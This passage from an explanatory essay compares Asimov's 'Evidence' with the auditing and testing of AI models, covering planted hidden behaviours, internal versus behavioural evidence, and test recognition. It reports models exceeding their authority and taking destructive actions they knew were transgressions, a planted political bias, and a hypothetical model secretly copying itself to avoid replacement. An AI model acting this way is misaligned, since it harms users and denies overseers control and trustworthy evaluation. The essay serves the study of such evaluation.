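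These auditors had an advantage that Quinn lacked, because all 56 models had a planted behaviour and the auditors were told to find it. The results don't show how often they would accuse a model with nothing planted in it, and without that figure nobody can work out how likely an accusation is to be correct. Sheshadri and colleagues also caution that behaviours planted by brief, narrow training may be easier to find than ones that develop by themselves.

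### Looking inside the model

Santos-Grueiro concludes that testers need evidence from inside the model. Two models that act alike in every test may still compute their answers differently, and a tester who can record those computations may be able to tell the models apart. Santos-Grueiro doesn't claim that present tools are good enough to provide guarantees.

Internal evidence can also help interpret observed actions. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in pursuit of a user's goals, and that analysis of its internals indicated it was aware at the time that these actions were transgressions. An observer who saw only the actions might have taken them for mistakes.

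Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young (2026), in *Questionnaire Responses Do Not Capture the Safety of AI Agents*, are less optimistic. They say that practically all useful safety assessments today are behavioural, because researchers don't understand the insides of models well enough for rigorous judgments. Results from Sheshadri and colleagues give this some support. Tools that examined or altered internal activity raised the auditor's average success rate on the easiest models from 40.2% to 46.9%, but made the auditor slightly worse on the hardest ones. One tool that pushed the models' internal activity towards honesty cut the overall success rate to 22.3%. It often made models confess to faults they didn't have, which the auditor then investigated.

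A different objection is that internal evidence, even if correct, won't persuade enough people. Greenblatt (2025), in Redwood Research's *To be legible, evidence of misalignment probably has to be behavioral*, considers a developer who wants to show that an AI is seriously misaligned, meaning that it pursues aims its makers would reject. The developer may need to persuade a company to withdraw a profitable product. Suppose the only evidence is a suspicious probe reading, or a method that decodes deceptive reasoning, and the AI has done nothing people can recognise as wrong. Greenblatt doubts this would prompt a strong response, even if good theory and experiments supported the method. He thinks convincing evidence must rest at least partly on behaviour that many people can understand.

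He still sees uses for internal methods. They may help testers find a situation where the AI does something plainly bad, although testers who search too hard may be able to make any model look bad. They can also support one interpretation of an act over another, as with Mythos 5. People who find the internal evidence convincing can take more precautions, and a company could commit in advance to responding to it.

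One case that Sheshadri and colleagues describe followed the first of these routes. The researchers had given a model a bias against AI regulation that appeared only when the conversation turned to specific laws. In one version, the auditor found the bias in 1 of 16 runs by conversation alone, and in 8 of 16 with a tool that breaks internal activity into recognisable topics. The tool identified AI governance and criticism of government as topics, and when the auditor asked the model about AI policy, it gave openly biased answers. Other tools did better, including one that only varied the prompts. But the case shows how the two kinds of evidence can work together, since the internal clue helped the auditor choose what to ask and the model's answers were evidence it could show to anyone.

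Byerley's situation is nearly the reverse of an AI model's. Anyone could understand an X-ray of a platinum-iridium brain, but he blocks the rays. A developer can record everything that happens inside its model but has trouble interpreting the record. In both cases the public has to rely on conduct, and in "Evidence" Byerley has learned to stage his.

### How a model differs from Byerley

Calvin's test relied on a constraint that allowed no exceptions. An AI model's good conduct comes from training, which makes behaviours more or less likely but rarely makes any impossible, so a breach doesn't prove that the constraint is absent. GPT-5.6 Sol exceeded its authority in 48% of OpenAI's trials and stayed within it in the rest. It makes more sense to ask how often the constraint holds in Sol, and in what circumstances, than whether Sol has it.

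On the invented figures above, one breach in an unrecognised test multiplies the odds of bad training by 50. That would justify an investigation, but it isn't conclusive, as a breach was for Calvin, because the well-trained model also slips once in a hundred times. Good conduct is better evidence here than Calvin allowed, because ten clean results in unrecognised tests count strongly in a model's favour.

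Testers can also copy a model and rerun the same situation, changing one detail at a time. Nobody could put Byerley back on the balcony with a different stranger, or see what he would have done if his men had spread no rumour. Most tests of a model leave no memory that the next copy could use. Calvin had no such protection in "Little Lost Robot", where one robot persuaded the others to adopt its view between tests.

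Testing a thousand copies doesn't solve the problem of recognition, though, since they may all pass because they recognise the test. The tester also has to remove whatever gives the test away, which is difficult because ordinary life is hard to imitate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Young give the example of a model that learns its company will replace it the next day and could secretly copy itself. A questionnaire states these facts in a few lines and asks what the model would do. An agent at work would come across the same news in an email, among colleagues' lunch plans and the fire safety policy, and nobody would ask what it would do.

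OpenAI researchers have proposed testing a model by taking real conversations, deleting the last reply and having the model write a new one. Li and colleagues tried this and found that the original model's style still affected how test-like a conversation seemed, even after they replaced the last nine messages. They recommend using real conversations from the same family of models as the one being tested, which a company can collect only once people are using those models.
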